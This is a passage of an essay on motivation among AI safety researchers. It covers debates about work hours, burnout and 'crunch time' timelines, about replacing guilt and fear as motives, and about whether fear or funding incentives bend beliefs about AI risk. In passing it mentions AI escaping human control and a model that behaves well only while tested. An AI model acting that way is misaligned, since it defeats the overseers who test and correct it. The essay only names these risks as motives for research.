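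She also pointed out that no single project decides whether AI goes well. Some projects are short of managers, so an extra researcher who barely qualifies may take up time their manager needs for other work. Even when a project has enough managers, a recruit adds only the difference between her work and the next applicant's. If the next applicant would have done 95% as well, the 4,320 hours add the equivalent of only 216. A person whom nobody hires can also stay alert and curious and contribute from somewhere else, so that person's 35 hours still count for something.

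Salamon's other main point was that researchers are still confused about how to make AI safe, so they need to notice when their work doesn't quite make sense and change course even if they lose face. In most cases, she expected people who average 35 hours a week to do this more than people who average 60. She offered no data for that, and a researcher absorbed in a problem for 60 hours a week might notice things a less involved colleague misses.

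Salamon also worried about what happens to a community that treats its members as units of labour. A friend of hers complained that, at a gathering of leading effective altruists, people seemed to ask which of 30 organisations you worked for, even though everyone agreed that none had more than a 0.1% chance of saving the world. They then discussed that organisation's plan, the friend said, and paid almost no attention to anything else. Salamon thought that ranking people by their usefulness to such plans makes them afraid to say what they really think.

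But she conceded that if AI safety depended on one engineering project with a year or two left, people working obsessively for 60 hours a week would probably produce more than the same people working 35. She thought long hours might even feel saner in that situation, perhaps with as much as five years to go, because people who kept to 35 might do it by shutting out how much the work mattered. She still wanted them to take holidays and regular days of rest, since otherwise they might work hard at "dumb subtasks". She also didn't object to people trying 60-hour weeks to see what they were like, particularly if the idea appealed to them.

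So the two of them mostly disagreed about what kind of problem AI safety was in 2022. Shlegeris replied that he agreed with a bunch of what she had said. Another commenter, Nisan, suggested trying several jobs and teams to find out whether there is one where you can work 60 hours a week, a more sensible experiment than taking one such job and waiting to see if you burn out.

### Asking too little

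Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, liked Salamon's essay and accepted that people in effective altruism overdo things more often than they underdo them. But he thought many people need to hear nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could achieve great things if they used their time more purposefully. He thought they were not fragile and didn't have to resolve all their personal problems before attempting something hard. Salamon agreed that many people underestimate their abilities and too seldom try scary things, and added that these are often the same people who burn themselves out.

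Her essay also gives Bensinger some support. She suspected, without much confidence, that an emergency can work as a wake-up call, as a brush with death sometimes does. It might lead a person to drop habits and supposed obligations accumulated by accident, and to attempt research that could produce something new instead of research with predictable results.

Some people may do worse when everyone tells them to take it easy. RedMan, another commenter, cited *Hegemony How-To*, Jonathan Smucker's book on activism, for the observation that some members of any movement want to be "hardcore". They want to make sacrifices and dislike being told to work 30 good hours and be nice to people. RedMan thought a movement has to find them something useful to do, or they will find something worse to do.

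Bensinger's more original point was that survival is an ordinary personal goal. A parent who saves for a child's education also wants the child to live long enough to use it, and dying because of AI is no better than dying in a car crash. On this view, people are wrong to talk as if they had to choose between a normal life and the noble work of preventing extinction, and wrong to call AI safety work self-sacrifice, since letting AI kill them would be a much bigger sacrifice.

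A reader calling themselves "cat from /dev/null" replied that this ignores how little one person can do. In the invented example from earlier, 1,100 people lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point over ten years. Each of them lowered their own child's risk by about 1 in 110,000 with 20,000 hours of work. A parent who cared only about that child could reduce the child's risk more by driving more carefully.

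The reply is right about self-interest, and the case for a career in AI safety still has to rest mostly on other people's lives. But Bensinger's point weakens the link between urgency and guilt. Someone who works on AI safety because she wants herself and her friends to live can feel great urgency without thinking she owes anyone her free time.

### Has crunch time begun?

Salamon's concession depended on there being a year or two left, and since 2025 more people have argued that there is. Early that year, a post on the effective altruism forum argued that there was a good chance crunch time was starting. It cited new models that gave better answers when they ran for longer, a cheap version of the same technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion over four years. The post called for heavily discounting any plan that would take several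 years to produce results. It also made Bensinger's point more strongly, saying that the danger was now so close that working on it required only a sense of self-preservation.

In April 2026, Nathan Labenz went further in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, his introduction to an interview with Ajeya Cotra. Cotra, who assesses AI risks at the research organisation METR, uses "crunch time" for a possibly short window in which AI can greatly speed up AI research but has not yet escaped human control. Labenz wrote that this window was "arguably here now". In March, Cotra had reported that some of her January predictions were already starting to come true. Labenz also mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, which had reportedly found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

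If they are right, the table above favours the sprint. With 18 months left, 60 hours a week produces 71% more work than 35, and the worker's exhaustion afterwards no longer matters. But she has to be very sure of the date. Suppose an hour keeps its value, and the work will stop mattering in either two years or ten. The sprint gains 960 hours in the two-year case and loses 12,480 in the ten-year case, so it is the better bet only if she is more than 93% confident that there are just two years left. The forum post suggested that even a 30% chance of less than four years could justify making short-term work a top priority. That may be right about which projects to choose, but 30% is far below the confidence needed to justify burning out.

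If the decisive work happens inside Cotra's crunch-time window, an hour there is worth more than an hour before it, so people who expect the window to open in a year or two should try to reach it rested. This reverses Shlegeris's discount until the window opens and strengthens it afterwards.

It is also not obvious that the field will be short of human hours. Cotra told the podcast that the leading developers are all moving towards a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align, understand and control the next. If AI systems do most of the experiments, people will spend more time deciding which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. A tired researcher may be able to keep a well-defined project moving, but she is more likely to miss the subtle mistakes that Salamon was worried about. But AI systems work at night and at weekends, and somebody has to be there if a bad result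 needs a decision within hours.

Someone who took Shlegeris's suggestion to sprint in July 2022 and burned out after 18 months would have left the field in January 2024. A colleague working 35 hours a week would have passed her total hours early in 2025 and worked about 7,400 hours by December 2026. Even if the value of each hour fell by 29% a year, the colleague's work would be worth about 13% more in total, and the colleague would still be there, with four years' experience, for the period that Labenz calls crunch time. Salamon was right about the dates, at least for anyone who would have burned out. This doesn't show that the same bet would fail today, when the systems are much more capable, but the bet also looked plausible in 2022, which is a reason for caution.

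Others think the decisive moment may already be over. *Have we already lost?* (2026) asks whether the AI safety community has passed a point of no return. If it has, neither schedule will change the outcome. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, predicted in *Into the endgame* that any survivors would remember the summer of 2026 as the moment when humanity either rose to the challenge or kept sleepwalking. Despite this urgency, the same piece asks people at AI companies to stop their frantic work, take a holiday, and think about whether they are making things worse.

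## The case for replacing guilt and fear with other motives

Nate Soares is as alarmed about AI as Yudkowsky, his co-author, but he thinks guilt is a poor reason to work on the problem. In 2015 he began a series of essays arguing this to anyone trying to improve the world.

In the opening essay, *Replacing guilt* (2015), Soares describes two ways that guilt motivates people. Some binge on television, feel terrible about it, and use the guilt to drive a burst of work the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they are exhausted, so they keep going to avoid the feeling. He wanted to help both groups replace guilt with "intrinsic motivation". He uses the term more loosely than Ryan and Deci do, since he would also accept what they call identified motivation.

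### What is wrong with "should"

Soares begins with people who feel guilty without knowing why. He thinks many of them have talked themselves into believing that nothing matters, or that they can't matter, while part of them disagrees. If they find out what that part wants, they can at least feel guilty about something specific, such as an unfinished thesis. He then blames much of the damage on the word "should".

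Suppose a woman wakes up feeling ill and thinks, "I should go to the pharmacy before work." The thought leaves out her reason for going and implies that she is lazy or incompetent if she doesn't. She can go resentfully, or skip the trip and think badly of herself. If she thinks instead that medicine would make her feel better at work, she can weigh an awkward errand against a day of feeling ill without believing that either choice makes her a bad person.

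Soares says that people who use "should" in this way give every alternative a value of negative infinity. A researcher who "should" finish her paper can't ask whether another experiment would be worth more, because anything except the paper counts as failure. Saying that she "needs" to finish it doesn't help. Soares suggests that she list what would happen if she dropped the paper, however bad, so that she has finite consequences to compare, though she may still decide to finish it. In *Not because you should*, he adds that nobody knows what they should do until they have compared their options, so the word can't help with the comparison.

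Soares also argues that guilt is a kind of threat, and that a good threat rarely has to be carried out. A villager who vows to break the legs of anyone who steals his food may never have to hurt anybody, but if he vows to do the same to anyone who looks at him oddly, he will be fighting every day. Most people never feel guilty about punching strangers, because they never do it. But a researcher who feels guilty every evening about going home still goes home. Feeling bad then makes it harder to work, which gives her more to feel guilty about. Soares thinks this produces a cycle of frantic work and depression, and he reports from experience that the frantic periods are often less productive than steady work.

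Soares's argument about threats proves less than he wants. Drivers who regularly get speeding fines may still drive more slowly than they would without fines. Similarly, a researcher who leaves at seven and feels guilty might have left at five without the guilt. Her guilt shows that the threat doesn't work completely, but the threat could still be adding ten hours to her week. Whether those hours are worth having depends on how good they are and how much the guilt harms her, and Soares's only evidence is his own experience and that of people he has talked to.

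### What Soares puts in its place

Soares wants to keep the pang people feel when they realise they have done wrong. He once arranged to see his girlfriend at nine, got home at eleven without having phoned, and found her worried. It felt like a punch in the stomach. He thinks the pang was useful because it showed him his mistake at once, and that days of regret would have taught him nothing more.

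For failures that keep happening, he recommends experiments. Someone who watches television all night when she doesn't want to can write down what led up to it, change something, and see whether it happens again. She can also decide that the habit isn't worth fixing and accept losing an occasional evening.

Soares wants the drive to work to come from caring about what is wrong with the world. He asks readers who see a beggar to let the sight hurt and turn the pain into resolve, rather than look away or tell themselves that nothing can be done. He then wants them to push themselves as hard as is healthy and sustainable. His model is Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children to safety during the Holocaust. In his telling, the Nazis tortured her and sentenced her to death, and she escaped and went back for more children. He imagines that she saw going back as an honour, but admits he has no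 idea what she felt, so her story illustrates the motive without being evidence that it works.

### Would anything get done?

One objection is that people who stop threatening themselves will stop working. A friend of Soares's said that if she didn't force herself to clean her room, it wouldn't get cleaned. Soares replied that she might find she didn't care about a clean room, in which case the mess was fine. Or she might start to worry about the mess, which would show that part of her wanted the room clean, and she could then find a time to clean it because she wanted to.

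He applies the same reasoning to charity. Someone who would like an ice cream but thinks she should give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation can promise herself never to donate out of guilt again. If she feels only relief, she never cared about helping. More likely, she will be afraid that she'll never help anyone, which shows that she wants to help. She can then weigh the ice cream and the donation as two things she wants, rather than treating the donation as an obligation.

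A third possibility is that the friend wants a clean room but still doesn't clean it. Soares calls this a "hitch" and deals with it in later essays, where the experiments are a large part of his answer.

A more serious difficulty is that the friend's messy room affects only her, whereas a researcher who discovers that she doesn't care much about preventing extinction and takes up surfing harms other people. Soares concedes that some people will do less good once they stop responding to social pressure, and that others may go on a self-indulgent spree first. He expects most of them to come back stronger, and thinks the world loses far more charity from people who treat their own wish to help as an outside obligation and come to resent it. He had no count of how many people belong to each group, so this is a prediction.

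While Soares was writing the series, three people told him that he had broken their motivation. One cared less about their work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and the third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves. Soares thought this was partly what he had intended, but he had only removed a motive and still had to supply another.

### Cotra's defence of guilt

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who expects crunch time, thinks such advice avoids the moral question. In *The missing mood about EA guilt*, she writes that she works a fair bit more than forty hours a week out of moral obligation, feels guilty when she falls short, and wouldn't want to be someone who didn't feel that guilt. She has little ambition of her own, and thinks that without the obligation she would have avoided ambitious and frightening projects and ended up in much more relaxed work. She has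 also noticed that the people she has seen insist that guilt only gets in the way are all men.

Cotra imagines a Catholic priest who feels guilty about wanting to break his vow of celibacy. An atheist friend could help him keep the vow, or could tell him that Catholicism is false and he should leave. It would be strange for the friend to tell him to give up the word "should" and listen to both sides of himself. Cotra thinks that if critics of guilt in effective altruism believe people have no duty to do as much good as they can, they should likewise argue for that openly, because hardly anyone thinks a thief's guilt is just an inefficient way to motivate him.

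Soares says that no authority outside us decides what we ought to do, and that people want the right thing done because they care about it. Cotra also doubts that there are objective moral facts, but she still thinks some people are doing wrong and need to stop, whatever their "true values" turn out to be.

Cotra and Soares disagree less about motivation than they seem to. Cotra endorses her obligation, which probably makes much of her motivation identified, and Soares allows for a "should" that a person holds with resolve and without resentment. Cotra also says she doesn't spend much energy feeling guilty these days. This roughly fits Soares's view that guilt, when it works, is a penalty that a person seldom incurs. They still disagree about people who incur it often. Cotra admits that some people hinder themselves by dwelling on their faults, but she doesn't believe others can tell whether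 she is one of them.

### Ngo on fear

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, extended the argument to fear in *Replacing fear* (2023), a sequence of twelve essays that he says owes most to Soares. Ngo treats guilt as a form of fear, often the fear of being a bad person, and wants people to replace fear with excitement. He argues that fear makes it hard to get started, steers people badly and causes inner conflict.

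Ngo's examples of the trouble with starting are people who are miserable about being single but never ask anyone out, and people who can't begin an important assignment because they can't bear to think about doing it badly. Both are afraid of what they have to do, as is a researcher who fears that her first paper will expose her as a fraud. The examples fit fear of extinction less well, since starting work on AI safety doesn't make extinction more likely, and some of the people Greenberg surveyed became less anxious once they started.

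Ngo's argument about steering is geometric. If a woman stands on a line between something she fears and something she wants, any step away from the first brings her closer to the second. A pupil who must learn mathematics to finish school is in roughly this position, so fear of failing can make her learn it. But most decisions have many dimensions, so a person can move away from what she fears in countless directions that don't lead to her goal.

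A calculation shows how quickly this matters. Suppose her goal is far away, in the direction exactly opposite what she fears, and she takes a one-metre step in a random direction among those that lead away from the danger.

| Number of dimensions | Average progress towards the goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 cm |
| 2 | 64 cm |
| 10 | 26 cm |
| 100 | 8 cm |

Even this example favours fear, because it puts the goal directly opposite the danger. If the goal is at right angles to that line, she makes no progress towards it on average. Ngo's real-life examples are people who spend years on a degree they don't want, or pursue promotions in a career they don't enjoy, because they are afraid of failing.

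The argument applies to AI safety, where a researcher has to choose a problem, a method and colleagues, and decide when to give up. Neither wanting to avoid extinction nor being excited about a good future is enough to help her decide whether to study the inner workings of language models or campaign for a law on testing. She needs a specific aim, and a fear can provide one. Someone who is afraid that a model will behave well only while it is being tested knows quite precisely what to look for. Excitement can also lead people to pursue the wrong thing. One reader of Ngo's essay blamed the race to build powerful AI on excitement without enough caution, though another thought Google had joined it out of fear of being left behind.

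Writing about inner conflict, Ngo claims that fear is unpleasant and undermines people's trust in themselves. He adds that success rarely removes the fear, so someone driven by it now will probably still be driven by it when she is twice as successful.

He thinks fear can be useful at the start, because it can get a person to leave a small town or work through the dull prerequisites of a subject before reaching the part she enjoys. The important thing, in his view, is to move away from fear once she is under way. He also warns that his claims rest mostly on his own experience rather than on experiments like those psychologists have run on avoidance motivation, and that some readers should do the exact opposite of what he recommends.

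### Dirty and clean fuel

Greenberg makes a similar distinction between "dirty fuel" and "clean fuel", terms he takes from Stephen Zerfas, who runs a company that sells meditation retreats. Dirty fuel means driving yourself with harsh self-criticism. Greenberg told Rodriguez that this often works for high achievers but does them great psychological harm, and that they may eventually burn out and miss their goals. Clean fuel is any motive that doesn't do this harm, such as working with a friend, promising yourself a reward, or becoming excited about a project.

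Greenberg argues that people keep using dirty fuel because they learned to when they were young. A teenager tells herself that she isn't doing enough, gets better marks, and concludes that she needs the self-criticism. At thirty, she still hasn't found out how she would do without it.

Zerfas makes bolder claims in Clearer Thinking's *How To Pursue Goals without Striving* (2026), an interview with Greenberg. He says that anyone with any dirty-fuel habits is giving up productivity and well-being. He used to be on edge for days after his company's quarterly planning, until he learned to tell himself that they might fail and that he would be all right anyway. He now sleeps better and takes more risks. He also mentions studies in which students who forgave themselves for failing a test studied longer for the next one, though he says he is sceptical of psychology studies in general.

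Part of the bolder claim is true by definition. Zerfas defines clean fuel as the mental habits that contribute to both productivity and well-being, so a gentle habit that made somebody idle wouldn't count. A researcher still needs to know whether any clean fuel would make her as productive as the dirty fuel does, given her temperament and job.

Rodriguez hesitated for a different reason. She said that if everyone may die, being very afraid seems to be "the correct way to feel", because it is proportionate to the truth. She also found it hard to give up the belief that fear and guilt would make her work as hard as she wanted to. When Greenberg asked her to imagine a magic dial that controlled how afraid she was, she said she would turn it much nearer to zero, though not all the way.

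Her answer shows that she doesn't think so much fear is useful. Fear also can't be an accurate measure of this danger, because nobody can feel fear in proportion to eight billion deaths. A driver who has just missed a head-on collision is about as frightened as a person can be, with only a few lives at stake. Rodriguez can keep her estimate of the risk accurate, and use it to decide what to work on, without feeling afraid all day.

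### Carrying on when the odds are bad

It is hard for someone who expects to fail to be excited about the work. In late 2025, Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* about how he copes, because Raymond Arnold, a fellow LessWrong writer, asked him to. He expected that almost nobody would be able to copy him.

One of Yudkowsky's methods comes from writing fiction. He considers a character who goes mad because the world is ending a cliché, and he declines to write himself that way. Another method is to remember that the end of the world is not about him. When he decided that his early efforts to speed up AI had been a mistake, he worked out what he had got wrong and changed how he thought, but saw no reason to put his remorse at the centre of the story. Soares similarly advises learning from the pang and skipping the regret.

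He also decides to stay sane. He compares this to a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up, puts that image in the part of his mind that holds his next action, and lets it happen. He says he isn't talking himself into a false belief about what he will do, since he treats the image as a plan even though it feels like a prediction. In the same way, he refuses to plan on falling apart when the news gets worse. He makes an exception for people whose brain chemistry is at fault, who may need medication.

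Arnold had found it helpful to hear that he could choose to be less melodramatic. Another reader, Kaj Sotala, thought Yudkowsky had answered the wrong question. He argued that people whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world may have no urge to do anything crazy, but still not know what a sane person does when the world may not survive. One reply was that staying still and dying quietly is already better than going crazy, and that Sotala could replace this plan with any better one he thought of. That is a reasonable minimum, but it wouldn't motivate anyone to work.

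In *Solemn Courage*, the essayist aysja (2026) comes closer to Sotala's question. She is writing a book meant to help reduce the danger from AI, and sometimes she can't remember why. Her sentences seem small to her, and she wonders why anyone would listen. Then the doubt lifts, although nothing has improved. Everyone may still die, and she may still be unable to do much about it, but to her this has little to do with the words on the page. She says outcomes matter but aren't what motivates her.

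Rodriguez instead grieves for the possible worlds in which nothing she does could help, and then works as if she can make a difference. Her motivation still depends on some chance of success, though a small one is enough. A motive like aysja's would survive even if that chance seemed to disappear, and it would spare her from working out each morning whether the day's work was worth doing. But she might also carry on with a project that had stopped making sense. She can avoid this by using the odds of success to choose her projects and ignoring them only while she is working.

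### Can people change their motives?

This advice is useful only if people can change what drives them, and the writers don't think that is easy. Greenberg says there is no simple way to do it, and Ngo spends four essays on learning to trust yourself before he gets to excitement.

Some readers try to stop feeling guilty and fail. *Things I didn't feel that guilty about before getting involved* lists one effective altruist's new sources of guilt, including wanting a child, wanting a permanent contract and burning out. The list also includes feeling guilty, because its author had read Soares's series and still had "all these unproductive feelings", so getting rid of guilt had become another duty to fail at. Rodriguez described something similar on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She thought being around people who prize self-improvement had led part of her to believe that she could just not be human.

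*Guilt that doesn't track performance* describes a guilt that comes as soon as a person stops working, before she has thought anything. Her mind then makes up a reason for it, and if she deals with that reason, she finds another. Soares's method of taking a "should" apart would not help much here, because she would be arguing with a reason she invented after the feeling came. It should work better for someone whose guilt comes from a belief she can examine, such as the belief that every hour off will lead to more deaths.

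People who do seem to have changed may be giving the new motive too much credit. A researcher might spend six years terrified of failing, learn a great deal of mathematics, and get a good job. Then she reads Soares, calms down, and does excellent work for 45 hours a week. She will probably say that care works better than fear. But she still has the mathematics, work habits and reputation she acquired while afraid, which a 22-year-old who starts out calm lacks. Zerfas, who calls himself the former "king of self-criticism", says that self-criticism helped him up to a point. Ngo's remark about dull prerequisites suggests that this path is common.

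Timing can mislead people too about whether a new motive helped. Most people look for one when things are going badly, and many would have recovered somewhat whatever they tried. Those who drop guilt and drift out of the field are also less likely to write essays about it for people who are still there. Cotra's evidence points the other way but also lacks a comparison, since she has never seen what she would have done without obligation.

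In a fair test, researchers would encourage a random half of a group of people starting their careers to give up guilt, and someone who didn't know which half was which would judge everyone's work years later. Without such a test, Greenberg's advice to try other motives in small ways on low-stakes tasks is safer than Soares's promise never again to do anything just because you should. A researcher could give up guilt on a side project for a month and keep her old habits for the work that her colleagues depend on. She would find out whether she can get started without guilt, but only studies that follow people for much longer could show whether she would keep going.

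## The case that fear and striving bend beliefs about AI risk

Soares and Ngo mostly worry about what guilt and fear do to a person's life and work. Other critics think these motives also change what people believe about AI. A frightened researcher may overestimate the danger or expect it too soon, and one who works very hard may overrate her own plan for preventing it. The frightened researcher can't easily check her beliefs by asking herself whether her fear is justified, because the fear may have distorted the judgement she would use to answer.

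### Old pain and new dread

Valentine (Michael Smith) makes the most personal version of the argument. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, in 2012 and left in 2018. According to his LessWrong profile, he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In 2022 he wrote a post offering a way out to anyone in the same state.

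In his worst period, around 2015 and 2016, everything felt epic. Even what to do with the rubbish at CFAR workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. This was often thrilling, but at other times he collapsed into despair, and he came close to suicide before he stopped.

Valentine thinks preoccupation with AI risk can work like alcoholism. A person has a feeling they can't stand, which may have nothing to do with AI. Thinking intensely about AI distracts them from the feeling but doesn't address its cause, so the feeling returns and they go back to thinking about AI. They don't notice this because the arguments about AI may be good and seem to be the source of their dread. As evidence, he points out that after a mass shooting some people are sad and others fall apart, although they all heard the same news. He concludes that the difference comes mostly from what the news stirs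 up in each person.

He also proposed a rule that anyone whose heart races over a problem that rushing won't solve is not seeing their situation accurately. His reason was that the body's alarm system is meant for threats that someone has to deal with within minutes. A commenter tested this by imagining a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days, locked in a room whose door has a five-digit code. Trying every code, at one second per attempt, takes about 28 hours. She doesn't have to escape within minutes, but she had better start trying codes. Someone else replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help her do it. That seems right, but it leaves a much weaker rule, which counts against physical panic but not against a steady sense of urgency or the belief that one may die.

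Several readers who expect AI to wipe out humanity said that Valentine's description didn't fit them. One would much rather have been building new things and was disappointed that circumstances prevented it. Another had worried about being too calm, pictured the end of the world to test whether the belief was sincere, and felt a quiet sadness but no panic. Other readers recognised themselves immediately. One had spent years brooding over AI strategy as a form of escape, and said that being able to stop had been a key step towards making progress on the problem.

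Critics accused Valentine of generalising from his own mind, and one said the post would have been very valuable if it had been about "some people". Another complained that the argument would work just as well against a baseball fan, whose every objection could be put down to addiction. This is a serious problem for the theory, because if panic shows that someone is hiding from pain and calm shows that they are hiding it well, no observation could count against it. One reader asked for a dozen or so signs that distinguish people caught in the pattern from people who aren't, so that everybody could check themselves and somebody could count the results.

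Ngo agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often go wrong, and said paying attention to his body had helped him get over his annoyance at the post. But he disliked the post's framing of a choice between being drunk and being sober. He expects that people still sorting out their emotions did almost all the good work in history. He also thought that telling people to deal with their trauma first could paralyse them, much as believing they must control everything about AI does.

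Valentine answered that people didn't need to heal completely before they worked on AI. They only had to get rid of this one pattern, or learn to catch it before it affects what they do. But he saw basically no point in anyone working on AI risk until they had done that, which goes far beyond his evidence. The experience of the reader who escaped from brooding supports the weaker claim that some people do better work afterwards.

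His second post, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), is more tentative and explains how the dread could spread through a group. He supposes that many clever people carry pain from before they could talk, perhaps because nobody held them enough. They can't remember it as an event, so it affects how the whole world looks to them, and they express it by telling others how terrible things are. People with similar pain would then agree. Their agreement would feel a little like comfort without providing any, so they would all sound the alarm again, more loudly, until the group had agreed on doom.

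Valentine wrote that he wasn't attached to the details and wasn't sure that anything like this was happening on LessWrong. The part about infancy could be dropped without much loss, because any kind of distress could echo in this way. A commenter on the earlier post described friends who announce the end of the world whenever a new model comes out and try to outdo each other's worry, since being more worried implies being cleverer. Another commenter knew two people with the same sort of dread about the environment, and thought they had ordinary anxiety and were using the fate of the planet as a respectable explanation for it.

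### The check in January 2028

When Valentine's parents were young, they heard warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation. They responded to later alarms with "Yep. This again." Valentine suspected that talk about AI resembles a Shepard tone, an illusion in which overlapping notes seem to rise forever but never get higher. He guessed that by 2028 people would be saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a human across the board, was taking slightly longer than expected but was about to arrive.

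He therefore proposed in mid-2025 that the community set a date to reconsider. If the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as it did when he wrote, people should stop and ask whether their focus on doom came from emotional distress. He chose the date because of AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes humans in 2027. He compared his proposal to a stop-loss order, which an investor places in advance to sell a share if its price falls too far, because she may not think clearly while losing money. He didn't ask anyone to change course before January 2028, and had even pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

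Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. He estimated that about 80% of recorded predictions gave no reason to change course in 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, said he had thought the timeline was that short, but now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. So even he would have thought January 2028 would probably arrive first. Valentine said he hadn't known this, because almost everyone he heard from was worried about the next few years.

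Reaching January 2028 without a dramatic event would be only weak evidence that the sceptics were right. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 20% chance that something dramatic happens before then, and a sceptic gives 2%. The worried forecaster therefore gives an 80% chance that nothing dramatic happens, and the sceptic gives 98%. If nothing does, someone who started out undecided between them should be only about 55% confident that the sceptic is right.

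Forecasters can also adjust their models in response to a quiet year. In the model published by the group behind AI 2027, one setting controls how sharply growth accelerates in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that changing this setting alone can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to determine its value. A forecaster could change it after an uneventful January and leave the rest of the model as it was.

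Even a large change in timelines wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous. One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* wrote that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence that superhuman AI is further away, but would be little evidence about what it will do when it arrives. The commenter compared the obvious test, building it and seeing whether anything terrible happens, to pulling a trigger to see if the gun is loaded.

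Valentine accepted that he had failed to engage with people's actual predictions. But he had wanted to know what people should expect to see if distress was driving the talk of doom, and he said the replies instead explained what would change their minds about dates. Timelines that kept slipping would be one sign, though a slow and noisy one.

Someone has suggested that a better sign is how much attention people pay to timelines at all. They argued that when advanced AI arrives matters somewhat for strategy but far more for people's emotions, so a community that talks about it constantly probably has emotional reasons. Using this test requires first deciding how much attention timelines deserve. They deserve more than a little, because whether it makes sense to burn out for the cause depends almost entirely on how much time is left.

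The Shepard tone is also hard to tell apart from real progress. One reader claimed that a single clever insight would close at least half the remaining distance to AGI. Valentine replied that such remarks had frightened the community for as long as he had belonged to it. Another reader pointed out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was a major insight from that period. Someone who said AGI was "two insights away" in 2010 and "one insight away" in 2025 could have been right both times.

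AI systems have become so much more capable since Valentine wrote that by April 2026 Labenz thought crunch time had arguably begun. January 2028 is therefore unlikely to feel like mid-2025, so Valentine's condition for a pause probably won't be met, even if he is right that much of the dread comes from something other than AI.

Kokotajlo's experience also counts mildly against the theory. His timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous twelve months, and he said that this had been really nice psychologically. Someone addicted to urgency would be unlikely to welcome that change. Another commenter objected that sprinting until 2028 and then relaxing was exactly backwards, because people should rest now and sprint near the end. Valentine agreed, but he hadn't thought that persuading people to rest in 2025 was a real option.

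### Who gains from short timelines

People can also hold mistaken beliefs because those beliefs bring in money. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued on LessWrong that much of the talk of imminent AGI was a scam. Someone who says a project will succeed within ten years attracts more money than someone who says it will take fifty. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, and by 2013 many people considered it a failure.

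Fear of a rival also brings in money. Taylor compared claims about AI with the "missile gap", the US Air Force's false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons, which helped justify building more American ones. She had heard people concerned about AI risk argue that a company or country that didn't care about safety would soon build AGI, so careful people had to build it first and discuss their strategy in private. Outsiders can't check arguments that are kept private. She also thought AI researchers punished doubters. They shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not produce general intelligence.

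None of this requires lying. If funders prefer optimists, sincere optimists will run the big projects, and the public will mostly hear from them.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam" for what might be honest reports of biased reasoning. He also thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias in the opposite direction, and other commenters described pressures that could cause it. In 2019 most AI researchers thought it more respectable to say AGI was far away. Some remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, and feared that more hype would cause another. Prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had said publicly that AGI was not close. Taylor had also cited a professor's tweet as evidence of hostility to critics. The professor said Taylor had taken it slightly out of context, and Taylor added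 a note to say so.

The incentives don't all favour companies, either. One commenter pointed out that universities and think tanks do well when a new technology seems to bring great opportunities and great risks, because people then need their guidance. Working out the overall direction of the bias would mean adding up all these pressures, and Taylor had described only one side.

Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether fear has bent a researcher's beliefs. She may have technical reasons to expect AGI soon but keep quiet because explaining them could help someone build it. An outsider can't distinguish her from someone who has no such reasons. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that she publish her probabilities and say roughly how much of her reasoning rests on arguments she won't share.

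Six years later, one participant in the discussion admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical importance. The people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that everyone else was underrating it. People can be paid to say something true, so Taylor may still have been right about their incentives.

Explaining why somebody holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever anyone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but there may still be a fire. If old pain or a need for funding would have produced the same talk of doom whatever the facts were, then the talk isn't evidence. That doesn't show AI is safe, so a person has to judge the risk from the arguments about AI.

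### How claims of emergency spread

Salamon compares claims of emergency to chain letters in a section that she cut from her 2022 essay about emergencies and posted in the comments. The section opens with her housemate trying to explain chain letters to a Jehovah's Witness at the door. A chain letter promises good things to people who pass it on, and it spreads because of that promise, whether or not the promise is true. Claims of emergency spread in a similar way, because people who think a cause is worth giving up their evening and annoying their friends for will tell their friends about it. Salamon had noticed that strangers on Twitter and taxi drivers talked about many emergencies, mostly unrelated to AI, and she suspected that many of these were not really emergencies.

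Hurry then makes the problem worse, because people decide less well when they are rushed. Con artists rush their victims for this reason. A flawed argument can spread widely if everyone who passes it on feels too pressed to examine it.

The reception of AI 2027 fits this account well. A footnote on its front page gave the authors' median estimates as somewhat later than 2027. But the scenario had its own website, and somebody made a video of it, while Habryka's acquaintances who expected AGI in the 2030s had nothing comparable. A casual reader could easily have taken 2027 for the consensus, even if nobody was dishonest or afraid. Valentine, who had been around the community since 2011, got a similar impression.

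Habryka agreed that the coverage favoured very short timelines, but thought this was partly justified because governments have to act now if AI might arrive in three years, whereas they can deal with a fifteen-year timeline later. Another commenter replied that short forecasts spread for reasons other than their strategic value, so it would be a coincidence if they received the right amount of attention. Readers should first discount them for being catchy, then add back whatever weight their strategic value deserves. Habryka said he would be glad to help make something like AI 2027 for longer timelines.

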